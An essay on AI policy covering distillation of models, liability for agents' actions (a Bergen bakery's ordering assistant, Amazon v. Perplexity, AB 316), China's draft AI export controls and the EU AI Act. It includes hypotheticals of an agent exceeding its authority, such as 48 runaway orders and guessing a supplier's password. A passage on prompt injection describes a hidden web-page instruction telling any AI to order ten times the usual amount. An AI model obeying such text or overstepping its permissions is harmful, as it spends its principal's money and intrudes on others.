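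OpenAI's terms show how hard it is to distinguish evaluating a model from collecting training data. Customers may use OpenAI's models for research, software development and the evaluation of other models, but they may not use the outputs to train a substitute for OpenAI's models, or to choose or grade the training material for one. The ban also covers outputs that were collected for an evaluation and later used for such training. Suppose a software company sends 10,000 programming problems to two models to see which is better, and keeps the answers. OpenAI could not determine from those requests how the company will use the answers next year, which the company itself may not have decided.

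Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Anyone might send this prompt, but it becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A large consultancy might still produce a similar pattern if hundreds of its employees used the same template. But it would not need stolen cards and false identities, so the possibility of an innocent explanation is a much weaker objection to acting against the campaigns Anthropic describes than to a general ban on learning from outputs.

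A provider that acts on suspicion will sometimes be wrong. The US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers to make the data they collect less useful. If the provider wrongly suspected the Bergen software company, the bakery might get bad advice about its flour without anyone knowing why. An open refusal or a request for identification would be fairer to a legitimate customer, who could then appeal, but a real distiller would also learn that it was time to change accounts.

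### What a rule should count

Rules about individual calls suit requests that are dangerous in themselves, such as a request for help with a weapon. They are little use against distillation, because each call may be permissible. Limits on accounts are not much better, as the average number of exchanges per account per day shows:

- Alibaba at its peak: 3,000,000 ÷ 3,500 ≈ 860
- Alibaba from 22 April to 5 June: 28,800,000 ÷ 25,000 ÷ 45 ≈ 26
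- Moonshot over ten days: 300,000 ÷ 5,380 ÷ 10 ≈ 6

A limit of 500 a day would have affected only the first of the three campaigns. A limit low enough to catch Moonshot would also block a programmer by midday. Closing accounts piecemeal doesn't work well either. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

A rule on distillation should therefore look at activity across accounts. It could require large providers to look for accounts that share payment methods, timing and repeated prompts, and to investigate when a linked group has collected more than, say, a billion tokens. BIS similarly adds up the computing power of linked data centres. Assuming a thousand tokens per exchange, Alibaba would have passed that threshold in a day at its peak, while the Xiaomi campaign would have stayed below it. Many honest companies would also pass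 it, so passing it should trigger an inquiry, not a penalty. If the inquiry found fraud, the provider would close every account in the group.

One provider may see only part of the pattern. Anthropic says Fable's safeguards led Zhipu to give up trying to distil its cybersecurity abilities, and that Zhipu then turned to a rival's model and used an older Claude model mainly to grade the rival's answers. The US agencies recommend that providers, cloud platforms and resellers compare their records, but this is only advice. In April, the White House likewise only promised to share information, help develop good practices and explore ways to hold foreign companies accountable. Reuters reported in June that the government had planned to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on the Entity List but held back to avoid worsening relations with Beijing.

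Uren doubts that anything short of a ban would stop the grey market, because it is very profitable and also serves students, programmers and hobbyists. That seems right, but a rule could still be worthwhile if it made large-scale collection slower and more expensive. According to Anthropic, SenseTime also bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors. Those people may have been using Claude normally, so a provider could find nothing wrong with their requests. A separate rule would have to cover whoever saved and sold the transcripts.

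## When an agent acts and who answers for it

An API provider can log every answer it sends without knowing how each one was used. A person may have only read the answer, or a program may have used it to spend someone's money. If a program spent money, courts and lawmakers have to decide whose act that was.

### How output becomes an act

The tools of the bakery's ordering assistant in Bergen are ordinary functions that a programmer wrote for reading the stock file, updating it and placing an order. When flour is low, the model's reply may contain a tool call such as

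`place_order(supplier="mill", product="bread flour", kg=2000)`

The model has no connection to the mill. The software company's program reads this line and runs the function it names. That function logs in to the mill's website with the bakery's username and password and submits the order. The program then sends the mill's confirmation to the model, and the loop repeats until the task ends or the program reaches its step limit.

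Some agents work through a web browser and need no special tool for each shop. Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, has an agent called the Assistant that can shop on Amazon. According to a court opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the Assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site.

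The same reply can be text in one product and an action in another. A chatbot might show the line above as a suggestion, and the baker might ignore it. The software company might run it in a test with a simulated mill. In the live assistant, it causes a real mill to set aside two tonnes of flour. The model's provider sends identical bytes in all three cases. It can see from the request that a tool called place_order exists, but not whether the tool is connected to anything, so a rule about API calls would have to treat the three cases alike.

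### One order in four countries

Suppose the mill is in Denmark, the software company is in Estonia and the model runs in Virginia. At 8 kroner a kilo, the flour costs 16,000 kroner.

| Where | What happens | On whose authority |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | The bakery's manager connects the assistant to the stock file and the mill account, and allows orders of up to 20,000 kroner | The manager's |
| Estonia | The program sends the task, the stock figures and the list of tools to the model | The bakery's, through its subscription |
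| United States | The model returns a call for 2,000 kg | Nobody's yet, because this is only text |
| Estonia | The program checks the price against the limit and submits the order | The bakery's, through its login |
| Denmark | The mill's system accepts the order and reserves the flour | The mill's |

Nearly all the computing happens in the United States and Estonia, but the effects are in Denmark, where the mill has less flour to sell, and in Norway, where the bakery owes money. The developer in Seattle, who knows nothing about flour, agreed to answer requests. Nobody decided to place this order. The nearest human decision was made when the manager set a spending limit, perhaps months earlier.

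Export law is of little use when an agent acts, because no controlled item has moved. China's October draft mentions agent technology, but it concerns the export of the know-how, not what agents do.

### Which acts need a rule

Agents' actions have no common unit like TPP or FLOP, so a regulator can't set a threshold for them in the same way and has to look at what each action does. An agent that reorganises the bakery's own files can usually harm only the bakery, which chose to use it. The case for a rule is much stronger when the action affects somebody who didn't choose to use the agent, when it is hard to undo, or when a mistake could do serious harm.

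The agent's authority also matters, because an agent may exceed it through an error or an outsider's interference. In an attack called prompt injection, for example, a supplier's web page could contain a hidden instruction for any AI system reading it to order ten times the usual amount. The model receives the manager's instructions and the web page as one stream of text, so it may return a call that follows the hidden instruction. The bakery gave the agent access to its account but never authorised that order.

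A regulator should also ask who last had a real chance to stop the agent's action, and what that person knew. A spending limit the manager set earlier may be enough human control for a routine order, but before a dangerous action, a person should see the relevant facts and decide shortly beforehand whether the agent may proceed.

| Act | Who else it affects | Can anyone undo it? | A sensible control |
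|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting the stock file | Nobody | Yes, from an earlier copy | A log |
| Ordering flour from the usual mill | The mill | Usually, until the lorry leaves | A spending limit |
| Paying a new supplier | The supplier, or a fraudster | Often not | A person checks the recipient |
| Accepting a substitute flour that contains soya | Customers with an allergy | Not once they have eaten the bread | A person who knows the recipes approves it |

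Judging each act separately can miss a harmful series. Suppose the assistant checks the stock every hour, the mill takes two days to deliver, and the stock file counts only flour already on the shelf. Each check shows a shortage, so the assistant places 48 orders before the first delivery:

48 × 2 tonnes = 96 tonnes, at a cost of 768,000 kroner

Every order is below the manager's limit of 20,000 kroner, but a weekly budget of 40,000 would have stopped the assistant after two orders. An agent with a payment card could also run up a bill by renting computers, and other rules might cover that too.

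### Permissions, approvals, logs and identifiers

Permissions limit what an agent can do, but how reliable they are depends on where the limit is set. If the software company only writes the limit into the model's instructions, the model will usually follow it, but a prompt injection might override it. A check in the company's program is safer, because no text that the model reads can change the program. The mill could also give the bakery a separate login that accepts only flour orders of a limited size, which would work even if the program were faulty. But most online shops give a customer one password for the whole account, so an agent that has it could also change the delivery address.

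Amazon and the makers of shopping agents disagree about how safely the agents handle such credentials. Amazon (2025) complained in a letter to Perplexity that Perplexity's terms let it collect passwords and payment methods while disclaiming responsibility for their security. Perplexity said in a court brief, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*, that the Assistant cannot log in to an Amazon account by itself and that users must sign in normally. Both may be right, because a company's terms can reserve rights that its product never uses.

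According to the same brief, purchases need a further manual authorisation from the user. This step puts a human decision seconds before the act, which is a strong safeguard if the person reads what they are approving. Someone who has to approve sixty small orders a day will probably stop reading them. A designer can avoid this by requiring approval only for unusual or irreversible acts, but the program must then reliably recognise them.

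Logs help people find out afterwards what went wrong. For the flour order, the developer has the model's replies, the software company has the tool calls, and the mill has the orders it received. Since nobody has the whole record, they need a shared reference number to match their parts. Keeping logs also reduces customers' privacy. Perplexity deletes Comet's screenshots within 30 days, according to PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit*. This protects customers whose account pages appear in them, but the screenshots will be gone if a customer disputes a purchase two months later.

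An agent identifier shows the other party that it is dealing with an agent and, ideally, whose agent it is. The simplest is a user-agent string, a line of text that a browser sends to a website to identify itself. Any program can send a false string, so adding a cryptographic signature would make the identifier more secure. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, notes that Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon recognise and block its shopping agent, the Assistant. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to Amazon, Muse, a shopping agent Meta launched in September 2026, does not identify itself while browsing either.

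Companies have a reason to leave the identifier out, since a shop that recognises an agent can refuse it. The shop's reasons may be commercial as well as protective. Perplexity has accused Amazon of bombarding its customers with advertising, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and an agent that goes straight to a product may not look at any advertisements. A duty to identify agents would therefore work better alongside a rule about when a shop may refuse them. Without such a rule, agents that are identified would lose access to shops that disguised agents could still use.

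Singapore has put these controls into a government framework, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which its Infocomm Media Development Authority launched on 22 January 2026 and updated on 20 May. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists four parts: assessing and limiting risks in advance, making humans meaningfully accountable, adding technical controls, and enabling users to act responsibly. The framework is voluntary, so its effect depends on whether companies follow it or courts and customers treat it as the normal standard of care.

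### Contracts that nobody reviewed

The law dealt with automatic ordering long before language models existed. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model statute that every US state except New York has adopted in some form, lets two "electronic agents" form a contract even if no human knew what they did or reviewed the terms. It also lets an electronic agent form one with a human. In their comments, the drafters treated such a program as a tool of the person who uses it. They also foresaw that later programs might act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the definition of "electronic agent" if that happened.

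If the bakery and the mill were both in Ohio, the bakery therefore couldn't get out of the first flour order just because no human had seen it. Section 14 leaves mistakes to other law. Another section lets a person withdraw after making an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if that agent gave no chance to correct it. This protects a customer who types 200 instead of 2 on a badly designed website, but doesn't seem to help one whose own agent makes the error.

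The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a more detailed text in 2024, the Model Law on Automated Contracting. It binds nobody until a country enacts it, which the UN General Assembly has recommended that countries consider. Under article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. Otherwise, the law attributes an action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose".

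With a hosted assistant, that description could fit more than one company. UNCITRAL (2025), the guide to the law, explains that the aim is to find the person with the strongest link to the action. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its operating parameters and the action, who benefited, and what the parties usually do. The software company controls many of the assistant's settings, but the orders are almost certainly the bakery's, because the bakery deployed the assistant, chose the spending limit and gets the flour.

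All 48 orders are attributed to the bakery, because an unexpected outcome is not enough to deny attribution. But an optional provision, article 8, may prevent the mill from relying on some of them. It applies if the bakery could not reasonably have expected the action and the mill knew, or should have known, that the bakery didn't expect it. The mill can rely on the first order, which was what the bakery wanted. By the tenth identical order in ten hours, someone at the mill should have called the bakery. Article 8 would not help the bakery if the assistant had made the same error a month earlier and the bakery had ignored it, because the bakery could then have expected the error.

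The problem is harder if the mill's order desk is also automated. No person saw the orders, so a court would have to decide what the mill should have known. The drafters considered a rule for establishing a party's state of mind in such cases. One suggestion was to infer it from the system's design and the circumstances in which someone put it into operation. They left the rule out, partly because national laws vary so much, so judges will have to settle the question. A sensible judge might ask whether a competent mill would have programmed its system to query repeated orders.

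The Model Law also does not determine who finally bears the loss. UNCITRAL separates attribution, which connects an action to a person, from liability for the action's consequences. The law does not cover the relationship between the person using a system and the company that supplies it as a service. The bakery may have to pay the mill and then claim against the Estonian software company under their contract, which may well limit the company's liability to a few months' subscription fees.

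Better contracts could prevent some of these disputes. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) sets out draft standard terms for the European Law Institute, which has not yet approved them. But a contract between two businesses, such as a bakery and a mill, can't bind the bakery's customers.

### Entering somebody else's website

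*Amazon v. Perplexity* is about whether an agent may enter a website if its user consents but the site's owner does not. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the US anti-hacking statute of 1986, and a similar California law. The CFAA forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. In March 2026 a district court in California ordered Perplexity to keep its agent off Amazon's site while the case continued. The judge held that Amazon's refusal mattered even if customers had let the agent into their accounts. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, paused the order and then vacated it on 4 August.

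The appeals court held that the customer, not Perplexity, had probably "accessed" Amazon's computers. The statute applies to whoever gains access, and the court called the Assistant "a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges also relied on the fact that Perplexity's servers sent instructions to the customer's computer, and only that computer communicated with Amazon. By contrast, in *Power Ventures*, an earlier case that Facebook won, the defendant's own systems had caused messages to go out directly on Facebook's platform.

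Amazon had argued that Perplexity could no more disclaim access than an arsonist could blame the postman for delivering a mail bomb, according to MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban*. The analogy is poor because the postman doesn't know what is in the parcel, whereas Comet's customers asked it to shop for them. At the hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested a better one, in which the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity enters. Whether Perplexity may enter depends on whether the owner's ban overrides the key-holder's invitation.

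The court also worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary users criminals. It found Amazon's evidence of irreparable harm unconvincing, including the possibility that the Assistant would not choose the best price or product. The court seems right about most shopping, since a customer can usually return a poor purchase.

The ruling is narrow. It concerns a temporary order, so the judges predicted who will win but did not issue a final judgment. They also expressly left open claims in contract and tort (civil wrongs such as negligence). Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), another law firm's analysis, adds that the result might differ for an agent with more autonomy, or one whose company's servers contact the website directly.

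The bakery's assistant works the second way. The software company's server in Estonia logs in to the mill's site itself, so under the same law the company might count as having accessed it. Yet the customer's consent, the order and the effect on the mill could all be the same as with an agent that runs in the bakery's own browser. Looking at the route of the messages may be a reasonable way to interpret "access" in a 1986 statute, but it is a poor way to decide who should answer for what an agent does. A company could also choose whichever route gave it the better legal position.

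Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider. On 10 September the court refused to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies mainly on contract law. In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If Amazon proves this, and the contradiction concerns how the Assistant reaches Amazon's site, the August ruling may matter much less.

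Amazon blocked Muse the same weekend, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from it. Customers saw a message saying that an unauthorised AI agent had violated Amazon's Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". Constantin reports that Amazon accuses Muse of scraping account data and apparently storing customers' credentials. Meta says that passwords go into secure storage, where Muse can use them but not see them. Even if this is true, thieves could target Meta's storage.

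Contract law gives Amazon a claim that doesn't depend on who "accessed" its computers, but the people who agreed to its terms are its customers. The Ninth Circuit said in a footnote that its ruling does not stop Amazon from regulating access through those terms. In a comment published with McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, worries that people could accidentally incur significant liability if they had to check whether they were allowed to visit each site. He also accepts that website owners need some power to keep out hostile visitors. Closing a customer's account is a fairly mild use of that power, but suing the customer for sending an agent to buy toothpaste would be much harsher and hard to justify unless the agent had caused real damage.

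### Blaming the machine

A company sued in California over harm allegedly caused by an AI agent cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars this defence for any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI system. California's Civil Code section 1714.46 expressly allows defendants to dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or present evidence that someone else was at fault.

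Those exceptions address an objection from the state's Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology industry group. Both groups feared that courts would read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved. A defendant can present such evidence for another purpose, such as showing that a different company's program caused the injury.

The law is mostly preventive. California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for legislators, found no successful uses of the defence. Its main example of an attempt comes from Canada, where Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, in 2022 that he could apply for a bereavement discount after booking a flight to his grandmother's funeral. The airline refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument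 and ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt $812.02.

AB 316 removes a defence but creates no new duty. Suppose a bakery in Oakland uses the same ordering assistant. The mill runs out of the usual flour, the assistant accepts a substitute that contains soya, and nobody changes the label. A customer with an allergy goes to hospital. In a negligence claim, the bakery, the software company and the model's developer can't use the assistant's autonomy as a defence, but the customer still has to show that at least one of them was careless. The bakery can argue that it reasonably relied on the software, the software company can argue that bakeries are supposed to check their ingredients, and the developer can argue that it could not foresee this use of its model. A court might well find the bakery or the software company negligent, but AB 316 doesn't guarantee it.

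### Who should pay

One simple answer is that the deployer, the business that put the agent to work, should pay. The injured customer in Oakland can find the bakery but may never learn which model it used. The bakery also profits from the agent and decides what to connect it to. Singapore's framework broadly takes this position. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, organisations remain legally accountable for their agents' actions, whether they built the agents or use somebody else's.

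But a small deployer may not be able to pay. If the soya bread puts thirty people in hospital, the bakery could go bankrupt with most of its debts unpaid. Requiring insurance would help, at least for businesses that comply. Deployer liability also works badly when a fault in one model causes small losses at ten thousand businesses. Each pays for its own loss, and none can repair the model or has much reason to investigate. An individual who runs an agent anonymously on downloaded weights may never pay anything.

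Making the developer pay would deal better with the shared fault, because the developer can correct a hosted model for everyone and can usually afford the damages. But it would also pay for harms it had no practical way to prevent. The developer in Seattle could not have known that the Bergen stock file left out flour on order. If the law made it pay for the 96 tonnes, it might refuse to let small customers use tools, or charge every customer for the carelessness of a few. The developer might also be unreachable if it is abroad or has published its weights and gone out of business. If someone has altered an open-weight model, that person may also have caused the fault.

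Liability could instead depend on control, with each party answering for what it could reasonably have prevented. In the reordering case, the software company should pay most of the loss, because it designed a program that could place 48 orders without counting any of them as pending. The bakery might pay a little for setting no weekly budget, and the mill might pay some for not querying the orders. The developer would pay nothing, since the model had returned sensible calls given the figures it received. This division seems the fairest, and it rewards people for taking the precautions they can.

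It is also the hardest to apply, because somebody has to assemble the logs from several companies, and the customer in hospital is badly placed to do that. The law could let an injured outsider claim the full amount from the deployer, and let the deployer recover the appropriate shares from the others. A contract that limited the software company's liability to its subscription fees could stop the deployer from recovering that company's full share, so the law would have to restrict such clauses, at least for injuries to third parties. The injured person would still bear the loss if the deployer couldn't pay and had no insurance.

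Even a careful division of responsibility leaves some harms uncovered when nobody was at fault. For example, two companies' pricing agents might react to each other and raise the price a region's bakeries pay for flour, even though both companies used reasonable tests and limits and neither designed or noticed the effect. Strict liability, which makes a defendant pay even without fault, could cover some of these harms. But with several agents involved, a court would still have to decide who should pay.

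The remaining position is that existing law suffices, and there is evidence for it. Moffatt won without a special law on AI, US contract law accepted contracts made by unattended software in 1999, and the Ninth Circuit interpreted a 1986 statute to decide who had used Amazon's site. General rules also avoid the need to define an agent, and a legislature's definition would probably be wrong within a few years.

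Those cases were fairly easy, however. Moffatt's loss was small, and one company ran the website, owned the chatbot and owed him the refund. Criminal liability could be harder to establish. Suppose the assistant, told to find the cheapest flour, guesses a password and opens a supplier's private price list. The CFAA requires intentional access, but the bakery didn't intend this and the program is not a person. Another judge at the *Perplexity* hearing, John Hinderaker, asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, according to Stockopedia. If it doesn't, and no human knew of the risk, there may be nobody to prosecute, although the supplier could still sue for negligence.

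Existing liability law also acts mainly after the harm. That is acceptable for a commercial loss such as surplus flour, which money can remedy well, but much less so for an agent that controls a chemical plant or changes patients' prescriptions, where the first serious mistake may kill someone. For such agents, the law should require limited permissions, approval by a competent person and a log before anyone puts them to work. Many of these activities already have a regulator that could impose those duties without waiting for a general law on agents.

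## A Chinese draft that separates the events and a European law that joins them

China's commerce and science ministries separated the five events in a draft of October 2026. Under the draft, sending a powerful model abroad is an export, but using the same model to answer a foreigner's API call is not. Under the European Union's AI Act, by contrast, duties begin when a developer puts a model on the European market, whether customers download the model or only query it.

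### Registration before the Chinese list is final

China keeps a Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited and Restricted from Export. Companies may not export a prohibited technology, and they need a licence to export a restricted one. The ministries revise the list from time to time. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* describes a July 2025 revision that dropped controls on traditional Chinese architectural techniques and added controls on making battery materials.

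Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026), issued by China's Ministry of Commerce on 16 October 2026, proposes 40 additions to the country's technology export controls. Of these, 23 are in AI and cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The rest are in biopharmaceuticals and solar power. On 2 November, China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed. Comments closed on 15 November, and the ministry does not seem to have published a final catalogue by early December.

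One duty is already in force. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, a company must register on a ministry website before it exports any of the listed technologies, and must work out for itself whether its technology is on the list. It has to name the recipient and the destination, and give the technology's purpose and expected price. Exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October also count. A company must register when it

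- transfers ownership of the technology abroad;
- licenses the technology for use abroad;
- comes under foreign ownership or control, along with its technology; or
- receives a notice from the ministry telling it to register.

The last of these resembles the "is informed" letters that BIS sends, but registering is much less demanding than getting a licence. The announcement contains no approval step, so on its face, even a company exporting something the ministries propose to prohibit only has to register for now.

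The trigger for foreign control covers foreign acquisitions, which US export rules mostly leave to investment screening. A foreign company can acquire a model or an agent by buying the business that owns it, without moving a chip or a file. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, by the Chinese journalist 荣 (2026), connects the new policy with Manus, an agent developer that moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy Manus that December for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. In April 2026, Chinese officials ordered the parties to undo the deal, and in August Manus said it was independent again.

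Registration has not stopped exports so far. 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a post from a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, reported on 22 October, six days after the announcement, that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing. Officials had discussed harsher measures with AI companies in the summer. RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, mentions restrictions that might have covered both open-weight and closed models, limits on funding for start-ups, and making it an offence under the National Security Law to steal or leak a Chinese company's model technology.

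### Three ways for a model to qualify

The draft would restrict the core technology of a large model, which presumably includes its weights, if the model meets any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10^26 FLOP;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters; or
- its abilities put it among the top ten in the world.

The first figure matches the one in ECCN 4E091, the US control on weights that BIS has withdrawn. The parameter test adds more than it seems to, because many recent models use only a small part of themselves at a time. In this design, called a mixture of experts, the model sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, so the computation depends on the parameters in use. Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters but uses 50 billion for each token, and a developer trains it on 20 trillion tokens:

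6 × (5 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^24 FLOP

That is only 6 per cent of the Chinese computing threshold and also below the European one, but the model would still need a Chinese licence because of its parameter count. Parameters are easy to count but only roughly indicate ability, and a developer could avoid the test by building a model with 1.9 trillion of them.

The ranking test would catch some of those. 荣 gives the example of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters but counts as one of the ten best models. But rankings depend on the choice of benchmark, and a developer may not know its model's position until other people have tested it. An unchanged model can also leave the top ten when competitors release better ones. That is convenient for the exporter and makes some sense if the policy is meant to protect a lead, but it makes less sense if the policy is meant to prevent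 harm, since the model is as useful to an attacker as before.

Two further tests depend on a model's training data, regardless of its size. The draft would prohibit exporting models trained on China's "core data" and restrict exporting those trained on "important data". Both are categories in Chinese data security law, and core data covers the information most closely tied to national security. A small hospital model could therefore need a licence even if a much more capable chatbot did not.

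The draft's chip rules are almost the reverse of the American ones. They would restrict the know-how for designing advanced processors and memory but let Chinese companies keep selling the finished products. 荣 expects companies to need a licence to plan a data centre with 10,000 accelerators for a customer in the Middle East, or to sell the source code that manages one. China is evidently more worried about foreign competitors learning to make the equipment than about what customers compute with it.

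### Who keeps the model

The commerce ministry's test for a model is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, reprints the ministry's answers to journalists, which apply the test to several ways of doing business abroad. Suppose a developer in Shenzhen has a model that meets one of the three tests:

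| What the developer does | Position under the draft |
|---|---|
| Answers foreign customers' API calls, or offers them an app or website | Not an export of the model |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | Not an export of the model |
| Runs a copy on its own cloud servers abroad | An export that can qualify for an automatic licence |
| Installs a copy on a foreign bank's servers | An export that needs an ordinary licence |
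| Publishes the weights for the first time | An export with an automatic licence |
| Leaves an earlier open model online | Outside the controls |

These distinctions follow fairly closely who holds the model. The API customer never holds it, while the bank has a copy it could go on using after the contract ended. The developer's own servers abroad are an intermediate case, because the developer keeps control of the copy but another government could seize the machines. An easier licence seems reasonable for that case.

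American providers have much less certainty. BIS's old opinions support the same conclusion about API calls, but the June 2026 order against Anthropic put that conclusion in doubt. The Chinese ministry stated its position before the rules took effect, so Chinese developers can plan around it. That position also leaves distillation unrestricted. A foreign laboratory could collect millions of answers from the Shenzhen model, as Chinese companies allegedly did with Claude, without anyone exporting the model. China may have accepted this risk because its developers need the foreign customers, and the developers can still close suspicious accounts.

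The exclusion for lightweight versions is harder to reconcile with custody, since the user holds the weights. A version small enough for a phone will usually be much weaker than the original, but DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student model came close to R1 in a mathematics contest. At four bits per parameter, a model that size takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on a good laptop. If the ministry counts such a model as lightweight, a developer could lawfully send abroad much of a restricted model's skill, at least at some tasks.

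### Open models and an automatic licence

The draft exempts open models only when the technology is already in the public domain, a condition that news reports often leave out. A developer that publishes a new model meeting one of the tests would be exporting it, though under an automatic licence that the ministry says will allow export almost as soon as the developer files. 财新's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), from one of China's main business news outlets, makes the same distinction between past and future releases.

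Publishing weights generally takes them outside the export rules in the United States, whereas in China publishing restricted weights would itself need permission. This requirement may make no practical difference while every application succeeds, but Beijing could slow or refuse future releases by changing the terms of the automatic licence, without creating a new system. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues similarly in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is not stopping the outflow now but is making clear that it can.

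玉渊谭天 overstates the difference when it contrasts the Chinese approach with American plans that treat countries differently, and says that China manages the act of exporting rather than the technology itself. The ministry also promises easier exports between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, so the destination will matter to some extent. And a rule that starts by measuring a model's size and ability is partly about the technology, whatever act triggers it.

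### Agents as know-how

The draft lists agent technology separately from models. An agent's design would fall under the restrictions if it met any of these descriptions, among others:

| Ability | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Planning | Splits a task into at least 20 steps with 80 per cent accuracy, and completes 90 per cent of the steps |
| Working in a group | Coordinates at least 60 agents at once, with 85 per cent consistency, in no more than twice the time one agent takes |
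| Using tools | Handles at least 200 outside tools and chooses correctly 90 per cent of the time, with the same success rate when combining three or more |

The planning threshold is lower than it looks. If each of 20 steps succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and one failure ruins the task, the agent finishes the whole task only

0.9^20 ≈ 12 per cent

of the time. A business would hardly trust such an agent with its flour orders. Many commercial agents probably do better, so the test could cover a large part of the industry. 荣 thinks it could catch productivity agents from Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu if those companies transferred them abroad or installed them on servers there.

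A separate test covers systems that direct at least ten units, react within 200 milliseconds and beat 90 per cent of people at standard games. It is apparently aimed at military uses but may also apply to software that plays *StarCraft II*. An agent that meets the performance thresholds moves to the prohibited list if its main use is in defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

If the Bergen bakery subscribed to an ordering assistant that ran in Shenzhen, the subscription would be a service, and the 48 mistaken flour orders would fall outside the export authorities' remit. The draft would matter only if the Chinese company installed its agent system in Norway. This limit is sensible for an export rule, but it means listing agents in the catalogue does almost nothing to make them safe to use.

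### One set of duties on the European market

The EU AI Act applies to general-purpose AI models, roughly those that can competently perform many different kinds of task. A provider's duties begin when it places such a model on the market, wherever the provider is based. This means supplying the model in the EU for the first time in the course of business, whether or not anybody pays. The Act's preamble mentions APIs, software libraries, downloads and physical copies as ways of doing this.

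Suppose the Seattle developer sells API access to a German insurer in March, licenses a copy to a Dutch bank in June and puts the weights on a public website in December. Export law would treat these as a service, a transfer and a publication. Under the AI Act, the developer places one model on the market in March and has the same basic duties from then on. It must keep technical documentation, give companies that build on the model the information they need, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training material.

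Developers of models that pose systemic risk have additional duties. They must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can also designate a model that used less. A developer whose model reaches the threshold has two weeks to notify the Commission, and can argue at the same time that the model does not pose systemic risk. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

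The channel does matter for open-source models. A provider doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for other companies if it publishes the weights and the model's design under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share them. The reasoning is that publication already reveals much of what those documents would contain. The provider still needs the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, so the developer of a very powerful model must prepare all of these documents even if it publishes the weights.

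The Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but the effect of such an order also depends on how the model is distributed. A provider that offers only an API can comply within hours, but Moonshot could not recall a copy of Kimi K3 already downloaded to a server in Lyon. The regulator therefore has a weaker remedy against Moonshot, even though the Act can give both providers the same duty to prevent harm.

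### Modified models and agents in Europe

Thousands of companies adapt models that somebody else built, and it would be wasteful to make each of them document the whole thing again. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, that would be

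(3.8 × 10^25) ÷ 3 ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

or about 25,000 rounds of the fine-tuning that Erben and colleagues describe. Almost nobody will reach it. Even then, the new provider's duties cover only the changes it made.

This spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but it has the same weakness as the allowance in the old American rule on weights, because removing a model's safeguards may take too little computation to count. The Act mainly addresses this by requiring the original developer to assess that risk before release. If the developer has clearly kept its model out of the EU and another company builds it into a product for sale there, the guidelines treat the second company as the model's provider. Otherwise a product could reach European customers with no one responsible for the model inside it.

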